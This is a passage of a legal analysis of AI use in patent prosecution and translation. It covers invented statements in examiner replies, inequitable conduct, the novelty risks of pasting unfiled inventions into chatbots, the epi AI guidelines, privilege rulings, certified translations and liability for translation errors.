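Robinson could strike the false citations from the briefs. The patent office doesn't normally remove a reply from an application's file just because it was wrong. The practitioner can file a correction, but both papers stay in the file, and competitors and judges can read them once it is public.

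US courts hold patent owners to what they told the examiner, as recorded in the patent's file. If an applicant clearly gives up part of the claim scope to get a patent, the owner can't reclaim it in a lawsuit. In *Springs Window Fashions v. Novo* (2003), about a machine for cutting window blinds, the owner argued that its statements to the examiner had been a mistake. The Federal Circuit said that competitors could rely on the statements and that the applicant should have corrected the record at the time.

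Suppose a US examiner rejects claim 1 over an older bottle whose screw-in filter contains silver. A language model drafting the reply correctly writes that the claimed filter contains no silver, but adds that the claimed filter, "unlike the earlier one, cannot be unscrewed". Nothing in the application supports this, but it sounds like a helpful argument, and the practitioner signs the reply. The examiner allows the claim because the claimed filter has no silver. When the company later sues the rival with the screw-in filter, the rival quotes the reply to argue that the claim doesn't cover screw-in filters. The company probably loses, even though the claim still says "attached" and the added argument wasn't needed to get it allowed.

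An invented sentence in a reply can therefore narrow a patent as much as a mistranslated claim can. It is harder to notice because nobody compares a reply with a source text.

### Inequitable conduct

A false statement that helps the applicant can have a worse consequence: if the applicant used it to deceive the USPTO into granting the patent, a court can refuse to enforce the patent. A successful defence of inequitable conduct, as this is known, makes every claim unenforceable, sometimes along with the claims of related patents, and a reissue can't fix this.

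Because the penalty is so severe, the Federal Circuit made the test very demanding in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011). The accused infringer has to prove two things by clear and convincing evidence:

- The statement or omission was material, meaning that the office wouldn't have allowed the claim if it had known the truth. Serious misconduct, such as filing a knowingly false affidavit, counts as material automatically.
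- The applicant specifically intended to deceive the office. This has to be the single most reasonable inference from the evidence, and even gross negligence isn't enough.

*Therasense* itself concerned the meaning of a phrase in an older patent on blood sensors, which described a membrane as present "optionally, but preferably". The applicant told the European Patent Office that the membrane was clearly optional, then told the US examiner that the phrase meant it was required for testing live blood. The trial judge applied the stricter test and again found inequitable conduct.

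Translations have led to the same result. In *Semiconductor Energy Laboratory v. Samsung* (2000), the applicant gave the examiner a 29-page Japanese document with a one-page partial translation that left out the most relevant passages. The inventor could read Japanese and knew what was missing, so the courts inferred an intent to deceive. The case predates *Therasense*, but his knowledge would be strong evidence under the newer test too.

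### Could careless use of AI count as deception?

An AI error ordinarily couldn't establish inequitable conduct, which requires intent to deceive. If translation software drops passages and the practitioner can't read the original, nobody has chosen to hide them. A practitioner who signs an unread reply full of invented facts is grossly negligent, but *Therasense* expressly held that gross negligence doesn't satisfy the intent requirement.

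Materiality is another obstacle. If the examiner has the older document and can read it, courts tend to treat a wrong description of it as mere argument, which the examiner is free to reject. This reasoning is weaker when the document is in Korean and the examiner has only the applicant's machine translation.

A careless mistake can still turn into deception later. The duty of candour requires practitioners to correct a statement once they learn it was false, and if someone who knows the truth lets the patent issue anyway, a judge can infer intent to deceive. The correction must also be explicit. In *Intellect Wireless v. HTC* (2013), an inventor had falsely declared that he had built and demonstrated the invention. A later declaration was more accurate but didn't admit that the first was false, and the patents remained unenforceable. An AI-invented experiment in a sworn declaration would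 carry the same risk, at least if the inventor who signed it knew that nobody had done the experiment.

A practitioner who suspects an error and avoids looking is a harder case. In other areas of patent law, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is very likely true and deliberately avoid confirming it. An accused infringer probably couldn't prove such knowledge just by arguing that, after hundreds of reported cases, every practitioner knows that language models invent things, because a practitioner can know that without believing that a particular reply contains an error. The argument would be much stronger if a colleague had warned the practitioner about the draft, or if the same tool had invented facts in the practitioner's last three replies.

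A trademark case shows what a stricter approach might look like. In 2021 the USPTO's trademark board held that a lawyer who signed a declaration without reading it had shown reckless disregard for the truth, and that this was enough for fraud. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision in 2023 on other grounds, without deciding whether recklessness is enough. *Therasense* makes it unlikely that recklessness would be enough in a patent case.

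### Do the existing duties suffice?

The USPTO and the EPO both assume that their general rules are enough, and there is a good case for this. The rules already cover invented text, whichever tool or person produced it, and Matos was reprimanded without any finding that AI had written his brief. A rule about AI would also have to define it, which is hard now that ordinary word processors include language models. Since nearly all the Japanese patent firms surveyed have used machine translation, a duty to disclose AI could put the same label on most foreign applications, and examiners would soon ignore it. The firm's ban, the only AI-specific rule in *Lexos*, was also ineffective.

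Some US judges go further and require lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-generated text. One of them sits in the Pennsylvania district where Mitchell filed his chart, but his order applies only to his own cases. Such a certificate adds little, because a lawyer's signature already certifies the same thing. It might have reminded Mitchell to open the documents, but he believed he had checked the chart.

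The stronger argument for specific rules is that general duties determine who is to blame only after someone has found an error, and in prosecution perhaps nobody looks for one. The penalties are also small compared with what a patent can be worth. Robinson surveyed similar cases and found that most monetary sanctions ranged from $500 to $31,000. If the error was merely careless, the owner can usually still enforce the patent, and competitors bear part of the cost.

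The general rules give the least help with translation. For a case citation, "reasonable inquiry" fairly clearly means finding the case and reading it. For a 60-page translation from a language the signer can't read, it could mean anything from skimming the English to having a second translator check every sentence. The offices have left each practitioner to guess how much checking is enough, and practitioners will be tempted to do as little as possible.

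A narrow rule could fix this without labelling every use of AI. It would require whoever files a translation to state whether anyone had compared it with the source text, who that was, and whether they had compared all of it or only the claims. The rule would apply to human translations too, so no one would have to define AI. Competitors would learn how far they could trust the English text, and courts would have a better basis than the UPC Court of Appeal had in the Viosys case for presuming that a filed translation is accurate. Some signers would no doubt report a comparison that no one had made, but that would be a false statement about something they knew, which is much easier to prove and punish than a failure to make a reasonable inquiry.

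## The epi guidelines and the secrecy of unpublished applications

Besides checking a text, a practitioner has to keep it secret until the patent office has received it, because in most countries even the inventor's own earlier disclosures count as prior art. Practitioners therefore need to know whether typing an unfiled invention into an AI service can destroy its novelty, but no court appears to have decided this.

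### When secrecy matters

The danger is greatest before the first filing, when software transcribes the Osaka engineer's call and a practitioner drafts the claims with a language model. A leak at that stage can leave the company without a patent.

After the first filing, a leak can't harm anything for which the company validly claims priority. It can still harm later improvements, and claims whose priority fails, like the one with the lost decimal point. National-phase translations of a PCT application are mostly of text that WIPO has already published, while translations for direct foreign filings are usually of text that is still secret.

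In some countries, an inventor's own disclosure doesn't count against a patent application filed within a limited time, called a grace period. The United States and Japan allow a year, but in Japan an applicant who disclosed the invention has to declare this when filing and submit proof. China allows six months, and only for a short list of events such as certain exhibitions and conferences.

The European Patent Convention has no general grace period. It disregards a disclosure that resulted from an "evident abuse" against the applicant, but only if the disclosure occurred in the six months before the European filing itself, so an applicant who used the full priority year would be too late. In T 585/92, an EPO board held that a patent office's mistaken early publication wasn't necessarily an abuse, so an AI company's accidental leak may not be one either.

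### Who counts as the public

According to the EPO's *The concept of "the public"*, information is generally public in Europe if even one member of the public can access and understand it and has no duty to keep it secret.

Much therefore depends on whether the person who receives the information has a duty of secrecy. The EPO's *Obligation to maintain secrecy* describes a conference whose organisers banned tape recordings but let participants pass on what they had heard, so the participants counted as the public. In another EPO case, a notary did not count as the public because he or she wasn't entitled to disclose the document. The duty needn't be in writing. Boards have inferred one from a development agreement, according to xepc.eu's *CLR I C 3.4.4 Commercial inter-relationships and interests*, an online copy of part of the EPO's case-law book.

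US law is similar. *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* (Golan, Cowles and Chaclas, 2026) cites *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), in which the Supreme Court held that even one person's use of an invention can be public if nothing restricts what that person may do with it. For documents, US courts ask whether people interested in the field could have found them with reasonable effort.

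### Following a prompt through an AI service

Suppose the engineer pastes a full description of the bottle into a consumer chatbot two months before the first filing. Processing the description and returning an answer probably doesn't, by itself, make the bottle public. In T 2/09, an EPO board held that an email hadn't become public merely because someone had sent it over the internet, and a prompt is sent in much the same way. But many AI providers reserve the right to use prompts for other purposes.

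The provider's staff may read an unpublished application that a user enters into an AI assistant. Best's *AI-Assisted Patent Drafting* warns that several providers, including OpenAI, allow some human access to chats, for instance to detect abuse. A reader with no duty of secrecy towards the user could count as the public. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without consent. Reviewers have probably signed confidentiality agreements with their employers, which would make them more like a notary bound to secrecy than a conference audience. The provider itself is a greater concern, because consumer terms usually don't promise the user secrecy.

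The provider may also train a model on the chat, which OpenAI's consumer terms allow unless the user opts out. Golan and colleagues argue that the invention could then become accessible to other users, even if the model only paraphrases it. They add that the USPTO's AI search tool can already find relevant prior art. That comparison seems weak, because nobody can search a chatbot's training data the way the USPTO's tool searches an index of documents. A model is also unlikely to reproduce a passage that it saw once. An opponent would have to show that, before the filing date, the model could have revealed the filter to someone who didn't already know about it. The first model trained on the chat may come out long after that date.

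If a model's answer did reveal the invention to a stranger before the filing date, that answer could be prior art. Golan and colleagues also consider a stricter view, in which the prompt itself is the disclosure even if no such answer appears. Under that view, the engineer's prompt would prevent a European patent, while in the United States it would only start the one-year grace period earlier.

The longer the provider keeps the chat, the more time there is for a data breach or a court order to expose it, though storage alone doesn't make it public.

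### From consumer accounts to local models

A user who turns off training in a consumer account removes only the training risk. Staff may still have access, and the provider hasn't promised secrecy.

Business plans typically rule out training on customers' data. Some also include a contractual duty of confidence, which is more important for novelty. Price doesn't reliably indicate what a plan includes. *Are professional guidelines making Patent Attorneys too cautious on AI?* (2026), by EIP, a patent firm that sells its own AI service, points out that only an enterprise Gemini subscription, not just any paid one, can guarantee that Google retains nothing.

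Specialised patent tools usually rely on a second company. According to *Use of AI in the patent industry*, a post on the patent law blog IPKat, all such tools send text to a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A firm therefore has to read the tool supplier's contract with the model provider as well as its own contract with the supplier. It should also ask whether the supplier uses prompts and users' corrections to improve its software, because a supplier can truthfully promise not to train a model on client data and still study that data to write better prompts.

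A model that runs on the firm's own computers avoids all of this, as long as the software doesn't send data back to its maker.

### What remains undecided

Under settled law, showing an invention to someone with a duty of secrecy doesn't make it public. Nobody knows yet whether a consumer chatbot's provider has such a duty. Golan and colleagues describe even the paid plans as untested.

Rulings in other fields give some support to the stricter view. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a California federal court dismissed a trade-secret claim in January 2026 because the plaintiff had developed the supposed secrets in ChatGPT and so had shared them voluntarily. She has appealed. Trade-secret law, however, requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep information secret, and an owner can fail that test without disclosing anything to the public.

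In the immigration case *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), Britain's Upper Tribunal went further and said that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain". Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that the judge contrasted this with "closed" tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

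If patent courts took the tribunal's statement literally, an invention would lose its novelty as soon as anyone pasted it into ChatGPT. They probably shouldn't, because the tribunal was dealing with lawyers' misconduct and other people can't find an ordinary chat on the internet. ChatGPT also isn't open source, and an open-source model on the firm's own computer would be the safest choice. IPKat notes that Copilot comes in several versions with different terms. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields argues that lawyers should read the statement in light of what happens to an uploaded document.

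For consumer accounts, a European court could reasonably decide either way. The provider is an outsider that can read the text and hasn't promised to keep it secret, which may be enough for an opponent to win. But users reasonably expect their chats to stay private, and a court might infer a duty of secrecy from that expectation. If a business contract requires secrecy, the inventor should win.

### The epi guidelines

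The professional institute of European patent attorneys, epi, reports that it has more than 14,000 members and that its council adopted guidelines on generative AI on 16 November 2024. *Navigating Ethical Challenges in AI* (Checcacci, 2025) sets out all eight guidelines.

The guidelines require members to keep prompts and uploaded documents adequately confidential and to find out how a model might leak them. A member who doubts that a model is confidential enough must not use it. If material from one client could resurface in another client's work, the member must set up separate accounts. EIP describes these rules as a ban on any tool that retains client data or trains on it. The guidelines are more flexible than that, since the level of confidentiality they require depends on the circumstances, but they probably do rule out such tools for an unfiled invention.

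Members remain responsible for errors and can't blame the software for them. They must check and correct AI output until it is at least as good as a competent human practitioner's work. For a translation, this again requires someone who reads both languages.

Before using generative AI on a case, members must establish "in all instances" what the client wants. They don't have to tell the European Patent Office or the Unified Patent Court that they used it unless a law, an order or the client requires this.

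Fees must fairly reflect the time, difficulty or risk involved. If software translates an application in two minutes, the firm can't charge as if someone had spent three days on it. It may charge for setting up the tool, for the subscription and for checking the result.

The guidelines are about generative AI, but their general principle extends the duty of confidentiality to "AI of any kind". A practitioner therefore can't avoid that duty by using a dedicated translation system. A separate disciplinary regulation forbids members to disclose what they learn in confidence, whatever tool they use.

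### How a client can consent

One member asked epi's conduct committee whether a clause in a firm's general terms would satisfy the rule on client wishes. The proposed clause let the firm use AI unless the client objected in writing in a specific case. Checcacci had thought such a clause was "probably not enough", because it gave too little information and unfairly left it to the client to act.

In epi's *Opinion from PCC on Interpretation of the Guidelines on AI* (2025), the committee agreed that a blanket clause doesn't suffice, because the client might not know what the firm uses AI for. The tool may also change. If its maker adds a module that drafts claims, the client's earlier consent doesn't really cover it.

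But the committee accepted standard terms, even those on a website, if they identify the main areas in which the firm uses AI. The firm should give more detail on request, to potential clients as well as existing ones. An internal AI policy that people can see only after becoming clients doesn't make up for vague terms.

The opinion also covers how much work a practitioner may delegate. Checking a draft made by another person or a tool can be enough, but the practitioner must know the key features of how it was produced, and the check must never be trivial.

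The opinion doesn't bind epi's disciplinary bodies. It also states the rule on client wishes less strictly than the guideline, which uses "must". The committee "recommends" establishing those wishes and says that firms should "preferably" comply.

Critics consider the rule unworkable. A commenter on IPKat pointed out that AI is now almost impossible to avoid in Microsoft's software, and that it was still unclear after the opinion which terms would be adequate. EIP objects that the rule treats AI as a shortcut that clients need protection from, although many clients want their attorneys to use it.

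EIP replies that the guidelines are only a minimum standard, and that a firm whose clients want AI can easily get their permission. The committee's solution also removes most of the practical difficulty, because a firm can state in writing once that it uses AI for translation, prior-art searches and first drafts, and update the list when this changes. Powell reports in *The epi AI Guidelines are attracting interest* that epi's working group has since issued more clarifying opinions.

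A client who never read the website hasn't expressed any wish, so the committee has made the rule workable partly by weakening it. For an unfiled invention, it would be better to ask the client directly and name the AI service. Even explicit consent doesn't bind the AI provider to secrecy, so it doesn't protect the invention's novelty.

### Sending an invention abroad

Sending an unpublished invention to another country can be illegal even if the recipient keeps it secret. Users of an AI service can do this by accident, because they often don't know where its servers are.

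If the invention was made in the United States, the applicant needs a licence from the USPTO to file abroad, unless a US application has been on file for six months. The licence also covers sending technical data abroad to prepare the foreign filing, so it should cover using a server in Germany to translate the text for the European Patent Office. The USPTO warns that the licence doesn't cover sending data abroad to prepare a US application. A practitioner who uses a model on a foreign server to draft the first US application has to comply with export controls instead.

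Export controls are unlikely to matter for a drinking bottle, but they restrict some technology in fields such as aerospace, encryption and semiconductors. Using a server in Texas doesn't necessarily avoid these controls, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The rules exempt data that stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, but an ordinary AI service doesn't qualify because it has to decrypt a text to translate it.

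An applicant who files abroad without the required licence can lose the US patent. The patent office can grant the licence retroactively if the applicant filed without it in error and the invention wasn't sensitive.

British law is narrower, requiring a UK resident to get permission to file abroad only if the application contains military technology or information that could harm national security or public safety. Even then, the resident can file in the UK first and file abroad without permission after six weeks if the patent office hasn't imposed secrecy. A secrecy order can forbid the applicant to disclose the invention to others, which would presumably rule out uploading it to an AI company.

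A retired attorney wrote in a comment on the IPKat post that about half of the applications they had handled in industry were under secrecy orders. For those, the attorney could have used AI only on in-house computers that the AI's developer could not access.

### Chat logs as evidence

Deleting a chat doesn't guarantee that the provider erases it. In a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and others, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve its ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. In December 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs millions of anonymised logs, according to the National Law Review. A district judge upheld the order, which covered about 20 million logs, in January 2026. Anonymising a log doesn't disguise a detailed description of an invention, such as a new filter. But protective orders normally forbid the lawyers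 who read such logs to share them, so giving the logs to the plaintiffs shouldn't make an invention public.

An accused infringer can also ask the patent owner for its AI logs. Baker Donelson's *Privilege, Discovery, and Litigation Risks in Enforcing AI-Drafted Patents* suggests requesting the prompts and outputs used to draft claims, reply to examiners and search prior art. A log could show, for instance, that a model's output had flagged a mistranslation to the practitioner before filing.

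Litigants may have to disclose their experts' prompts too. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling on prompts that an expert's team had used to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

### United States v. Heppner and other rulings

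Two US rules can keep an opposing party from obtaining prompts. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected both. Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out a possible defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these chats when it searched his home.

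Judge Rakoff held that Heppner's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner hadn't used it to get legal advice. They also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner waived privilege in anything from his lawyers that he typed into Claude. Work-product protection didn't apply because he had used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff added that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

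Other judges have been more protective:

- In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, on the day of Rakoff's oral ruling, a Michigan magistrate judge refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over her AI materials. AI programs are tools, so using one doesn't disclose anything to an opponent.
- In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has also given up confidentiality, as Desai and Haars (2026), in *AI, privilege, and discovery in view of 'Heppner' and 'Morgan'*, recount.
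- In *Tate*, a Texas business court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a party that did have lawyers.
- In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a man's entire ChatGPT account.

*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls *Heppner* the lone outlier, but the four more protective rulings help patent owners little because they all concerned work product. Baker Donelson points out that practitioners write applications to get a patent, and usually not in anticipation of a lawsuit. For drafts, translations and invention disclosures, the owner therefore has to rely mostly on attorney-client privilege, and the four rulings don't settle whether that privilege survives the use of a consumer chatbot.

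Practitioners are still in a better position than Heppner was. The Federal Circuit held in *In re Spalding* (2000) that an inventor's report to the company's lawyers can be privileged, and in 2016 it recognised a privilege for patent agents. Heppner had neither a professional in charge nor a confidential tool, while a practitioner who uses a service with a duty of secrecy has both. An engineer who develops an idea alone in a consumer chatbot is in a position much closer to Heppner's.

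Using AI on an opponent's documents can also violate a court order. The *Morgan* court barred the parties from putting confidential evidence into an AI system unless the provider's contract forbids training on it and limits disclosure. Running the other side's Korean laboratory notes through a free translation tool could violate such an order. In *Tate*, the judge protected a party's chats with ChatGPT but made the party identify every document from the other side that it had shared in them.

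### Comparing the protections

Golan and colleagues recommend filing a provisional application, an inexpensive first filing in the US, before discussing an invention with AI. Filing first is the best protection for novelty, but it covers only what the application contains. A hasty filing may leave out detail that a later claim needs.

The epi guidelines also advise keeping a record of prompts and settings. Baker Botts recommends usage logs too, in case someone later challenges an invention's confidentiality. An opponent may demand these logs, so it seems wiser to record the tool, the contract terms and the date than to keep every draft.

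| Protection | What it helps with | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off training | Keeps the invention out of future models | Staff access, storage and the missing duty of secrecy |
| Business contract with a duty of secrecy | Novelty, privilege and the duty to the client | Export controls, data breaches, and other suppliers unless they are bound too |
| Zero retention | Later breaches and court orders to the provider | Copies on the firm's computers |
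| Local model | Access by AI companies | Foreign nationals on the staff, if the technology is controlled; demands for the firm's own logs |
| Filing first | Novelty of what the application discloses | Later improvements, export controls and client confidentiality |
| Client's consent | The epi rule on client wishes | Novelty and export controls |
| US foreign-filing licence | Translation abroad for a foreign filing | Drafting a US application on a foreign server |
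| Use under a lawyer's direction | The claim to privilege | Prompts behind an expert's opinion |
| Record of tools and terms | Proof that the text stayed confidential | An opponent's demand for the record |

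## Certified translations: who is liable and how the text is checked

A person must sign a statement that a certified translation is accurate, even if software produced the text.

### Who may sign

An applicant may file a US application in another language but must then supply an English translation with "a statement that the translation is accurate", according to the eCFR. The rule doesn't specify who signs the statement, so it can come from the translator, an agency's manager or the practitioner. The USPTO is stricter about documents it records, such as the transfer of a patent to a new owner. The individual who made the translation must sign it, under the rule reproduced in BlueIron IP's *37 CFR § 3.26 English language requirement*.

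American certificates tend to follow a formula like the one in IU Indianapolis' *Translation of Foreign Language Documents*, which the university uses for diplomas and similar papers. The signer certifies that they are competent to translate from the language and that the English is an accurate translation of the original. The signer does not need a notary or an official title.

The EPO normally doesn't require a certificate and may ask for one only if it seriously doubts a translation's accuracy, according to the EPO's *Chapter VII*, part of its examination guidelines. An applicant who then misses the deadline for filing the certificate is generally treated as if they had never filed the translation, though there is a procedure for remedying this. The underlying rule, in the EPO's *Chapter I*, doesn't specify who must sign the certificate. National rules can be stricter. Spain, for example,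 has traditionally required translations of European patents to come from a patent agent or a sworn translator.

### Whether a post-editor can sign

The usual certificate covers the finished translation, so it can be true even if a machine wrote the first draft. A post-editor who reads both languages can honestly sign it after comparing every sentence with the source text, but not if they only polished the English, or compared the claims and skimmed the description.

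It is less clear whether a post-editor counts as "the individual making the translation". Someone who has compared and corrected every sentence arguably does, while someone who pasted the text into DeepL doesn't. The signer can avoid the question by describing what happened:

> I read Japanese and English. A machine translation system produced the first draft. I compared the whole draft with the Japanese text and corrected it, and I believe the result is a complete and accurate translation.

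This wording also tells a court how far it can trust the text, which the standard formula doesn't.

### Seed v. Westerman: a patent lost without a translation error

Seed, a Japanese company, invented a dispenser for correction tape. It filed in Japan in July 1991, filed a PCT application in Japanese in July 1992, and filed an English version in the United States in March 1993. A competitor, Stevens, already had a US patent on the same invention, with an effective date of February 1993. To establish an earlier date, Seed had to rely on its earlier filings. The Japanese application was more than a year older than the US one, so Seed could use it only if the PCT application linked the two.

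The patent office required a translation of any foreign-language application used in this way, and an affidavit that the translation was accurate. Seed's lawyers filed a translation of the Japanese application but not of the PCT application. The Federal Circuit therefore ruled for Stevens in 2004, and Seed sued its lawyers.

In *Seed Co. Ltd. v. Westerman* (2016), the lawyers argued that the American application was itself a translation of the PCT application. The D.C. Circuit gave this argument little weight because the lawyers hadn't identified the application as a translation and nobody had sworn that it was accurate. The opponent and the patent office therefore couldn't have known that it was an accurate translation.

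The lawyers also claimed the protection that US law gives to reasonable professional judgment. That protection typically covers a choice between options that each have advantages, such as which arguments to fit into a short brief, but leaving out a translation had no obvious advantage. They also had no memo or email showing they had considered the question, so a jury could infer that they hadn't taken reasonable care. The judges sent the claim back for trial without deciding whether the lawyers had been negligent.

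Some of the lawyers had meanwhile split off into another firm, and the claim against them was six days late. The three-year time limit ran from 4 May 2004, but Seed's agreement with them to pause it took effect on 10 May 2007. Seed then blamed bad advice about the deadline. IPWatchdog (2020) reports that Seed lost that argument in 2020, partly because its new lawyers should have worked out the deadline themselves.

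*Seed* appears to be the only decided malpractice claim over a patent translation, and it did not involve a mistranslation. No court seems to have decided a claim against a patent translator or translation agency.

Translation errors can do serious harm. The American Translators Association describes a Russian patent whose translation had "average" particle size instead of "median". The Russian office refused to correct the word, and the owner lost the entire patent to prior art that mentioned an average. Such disputes probably go unreported because the parties settle them privately or the owner finds out too late. Gray's *Risks (and safeguards) in the use of AI by IP professionals* quotes a warning from the British patent attorneys' institute that the consequences of AI errors may emerge only in litigation or licensing talks years later.

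### From the owner to the AI supplier

Suppose the bottle company's Japanese PCT application has "attached", but the English translation filed at the EPO has "glued". Nobody notices before grant, and afterwards the company can't broaden the claim. A rival sells a bottle with a screw-in filter, and the company gets no licence fees from it. The company's European attorney had ordered the translation from an agency, which had hired a freelance translator to post-edit the output of a commercial AI model.

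The company's contract is with the attorney, so it will probably sue the attorney first. To win, the company has to show that the attorney failed to use the care and skill expected of a patent attorney, for instance by filing machine output that nobody had compared with the Japanese. An error alone isn't enough. Using AI is no defence, and Khomyakov writes that professional liability rests with the attorney rather than the model.

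The attorney has a stronger defense if the client supplied the translation. In a 2021 New York case, a law firm wasn't liable for a patent lost because of wrong facts from its client, since the firm had only undertaken to file the application, not to verify the information. Commercial Division Blog's *Loss of Patent Protection Caused by Client's Failure to Give its Counsel* quotes the decision. A translation differs from those facts because the attorney can have someone else check it, so the attorney and client should agree in writing who will compare it with the original.

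The attorney can try to recover the money from the agency under their contract, but the agency's terms probably cap its liability. The company has no contract with the agency, so to sue it directly, the company would need a claim in negligence, and courts are reluctant to allow those for purely financial losses.

The closest decided case concerns a wrong date. The neurosurgeon James Robinson hired the law firm FisherBroyles to patent a spinal implant, and the firm hired CPA Global to enter dates in its deadline software. In March 2014 a CPA employee typed a priority date of 15 March 2014 instead of 15 March 2013, so the software calculated the foreign deadlines a year too late. The firm never checked the entry and discovered the error only in September 2016, when it tried to file in Japan, China and Europe.

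Robinson sued both companies. Karpan (2024), in *Georgia High Court Won't Hear Missed Patent Deadline Case*, puts the claim at nearly $102 million. The Georgia Court of Appeals ruled for CPA in *Robinson et al. v. CPA Global Support Services, LLC* (2024). CPA knew that the law firm had clients, but its purpose in entering the date was not to make them rely on it. Its contract also stated that its work was for the firm's use only and excluded liability to anyone else. Even the firm could recover no more than the fees for the preceding twelve months. Crouch (2024), in *Docketing Nightmare*, observes that attorneys are often caught between a client who can sue them and a supplier from whom they may recover very little.

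A translation agency could use the same defence, but its position is weaker if it has signed a certificate, because a certificate is meant for other people to rely on. If the certificate names the patent owner, the agency can hardly argue that it never expected the owner to rely on it.

The agency can sue the freelance translator for breach of contract, but a translator who earned €600 for the job is unlikely to be able to pay €1 million in damages.

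The AI supplier is better able to pay, but in its terms it usually tells users to check the output and limits damages to a small sum. Under a cap like CPA's, a customer who pays €200 a month could recover at most €2,400. Some legal systems restrict such caps; English law, for example, requires a cap in a company's standard terms to be reasonable. But a supplier that told professional users to check everything has a good argument that they should have. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they compensate only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't help a company that has lost a patent.

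The patent owner or the attorney's insurer therefore bears most of the loss. This seems acceptable for the attorney, who can choose how much checking to order. It is less satisfactory that the supplier has so little at stake, because it then has less reason to reduce rare but expensive errors.

### What the lost patent was worth

An attorney who admits negligence may still owe very little in damages. The British firm Carpmaels & Ransford missed the deadline to appeal the revocation of a BASF patent on treating exhaust gases. BASF claimed more than $1 billion, but the High Court awarded only nominal damages, according to Legal Futures' *Law firm escapes $1bn claim despite admitted negligence*.

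The judge found that Carpmaels owed a duty only to the BASF company that held the patent, not to the three sister companies that would have sold the products. Having the patent wouldn't have changed which supplier the carmakers chose, and the appeal would probably have failed anyway.

The bottle company would face the same questions. Its loss is roughly

L = p × q × V

where p is the probability that the claim would have been valid with the right word, q is the probability that the rival would then have paid for a licence, and V is the value of that licence. If V is €5 million, p is 60% and q is 50%, the loss is €1.5 million. An English court can award damages for a lost chance, so it might award something like this sum. American courts more often ask whether the owner would probably have received the money. The combined probability is only 30%, so the company might get nothing.

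The first probability is a problem for the owner. If the 2009 catalogue shows a screw-in filter, the attorney can argue that the correct translation, "attached", would have made the claim invalid and therefore worthless.

Repair costs are much easier to prove. Wolters Kluwer's *On the professional liability of patent agents* describes a rare Danish case in which Ametek claimed from its patent agents, Zacco, the fees it had paid American lawyers to correct a mistake. An owner who finds a translation error early may have no other loss. The owner should tell the attorney immediately, because a correction may still be possible and the time limit for suing may already be running.

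Large claims in the news are therefore a poor guide to what owners receive. Two reported figures, for example, are demands rather than awards. A New York inventor demanded $5.9 million over wrong dimensions in a patent on bra inserts (ABA Journal, *Patent lawyer faces $5.9M malpractice suit over wrong bra-insert dimensions*), and a defunct technology company is seeking $100 million over an application it says its lawyers bungled (Bloomberg Law, *Norton Rose Hit With $100 Million Suit in Botched Patent Bid*, 2026).

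### What insurance may leave out

Attorneys and some translators carry professional liability insurance, but an error in a patent can easily fall outside it. These policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the error happened. A freelancer who has retired and stopped paying premiums may therefore have no cover when a ten-year-old mistake comes to light in a lawsuit.

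Insurance policies also commonly exclude dishonesty and promises that go beyond the ordinary duty of care. A translator who certifies a translation without comparing it with the original may lose cover under the first exclusion, and one who guarantees that a translation is free of errors may lose it under the second. The wording "I believe the result is accurate" is safer and more honest than such a guarantee.

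Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from their coverage. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a very broad AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. An attorney or agency that uses machine translation should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers the resulting errors, and ask again at every renewal.

### What the ISO standards require

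An agency may offer certification to an international standard as evidence of quality. Three standards are relevant, and only one covers machine translation.

ISO 17100 (2015) covers human translation and expressly excludes post-edited machine translation. Translators must check their own work, and a second person must then compare the translation with the source text. Translators need a translation degree, another degree plus two years of professional experience, or five years of experience.

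ISO 18587, from 2017, covers full post-editing of machine translation. CertBetter's *ISO 18587 A Beginner Guide to Post-Editing of Machine Translation Output* says this should produce a text like a professional human translation, "with no loss or addition of meaning". Light post-editing only makes the text comprehensible, so nobody should certify the result as accurate. Post-editors need qualifications much like those ISO 17100 requires of translators. But ISO 18587 doesn't require a second person to compare the translation with the source, as ISO 17100 does, although a fluent machine draft probably needs that check more than a human translation does.

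ISO 20771 (2020) sets requirements for individual legal translators, including legal knowledge and continued training. It would suit patent claims, but it also excludes machine translation, even with post-editing.

All three standards predate the widespread use of language models for translation. They don't require an agency to record the prompt or the model's version, or to test again when the supplier replaces the model. They also set no maximum error rate for a patent claim, so an agency could follow ISO 18587 fully and still deliver an error like "glued". A patent owner can close part of the gap with a contract that requires full post-editing under ISO 18587, followed by the second-person comparison from ISO 17100.

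### Why reviewers miss errors in fluent text

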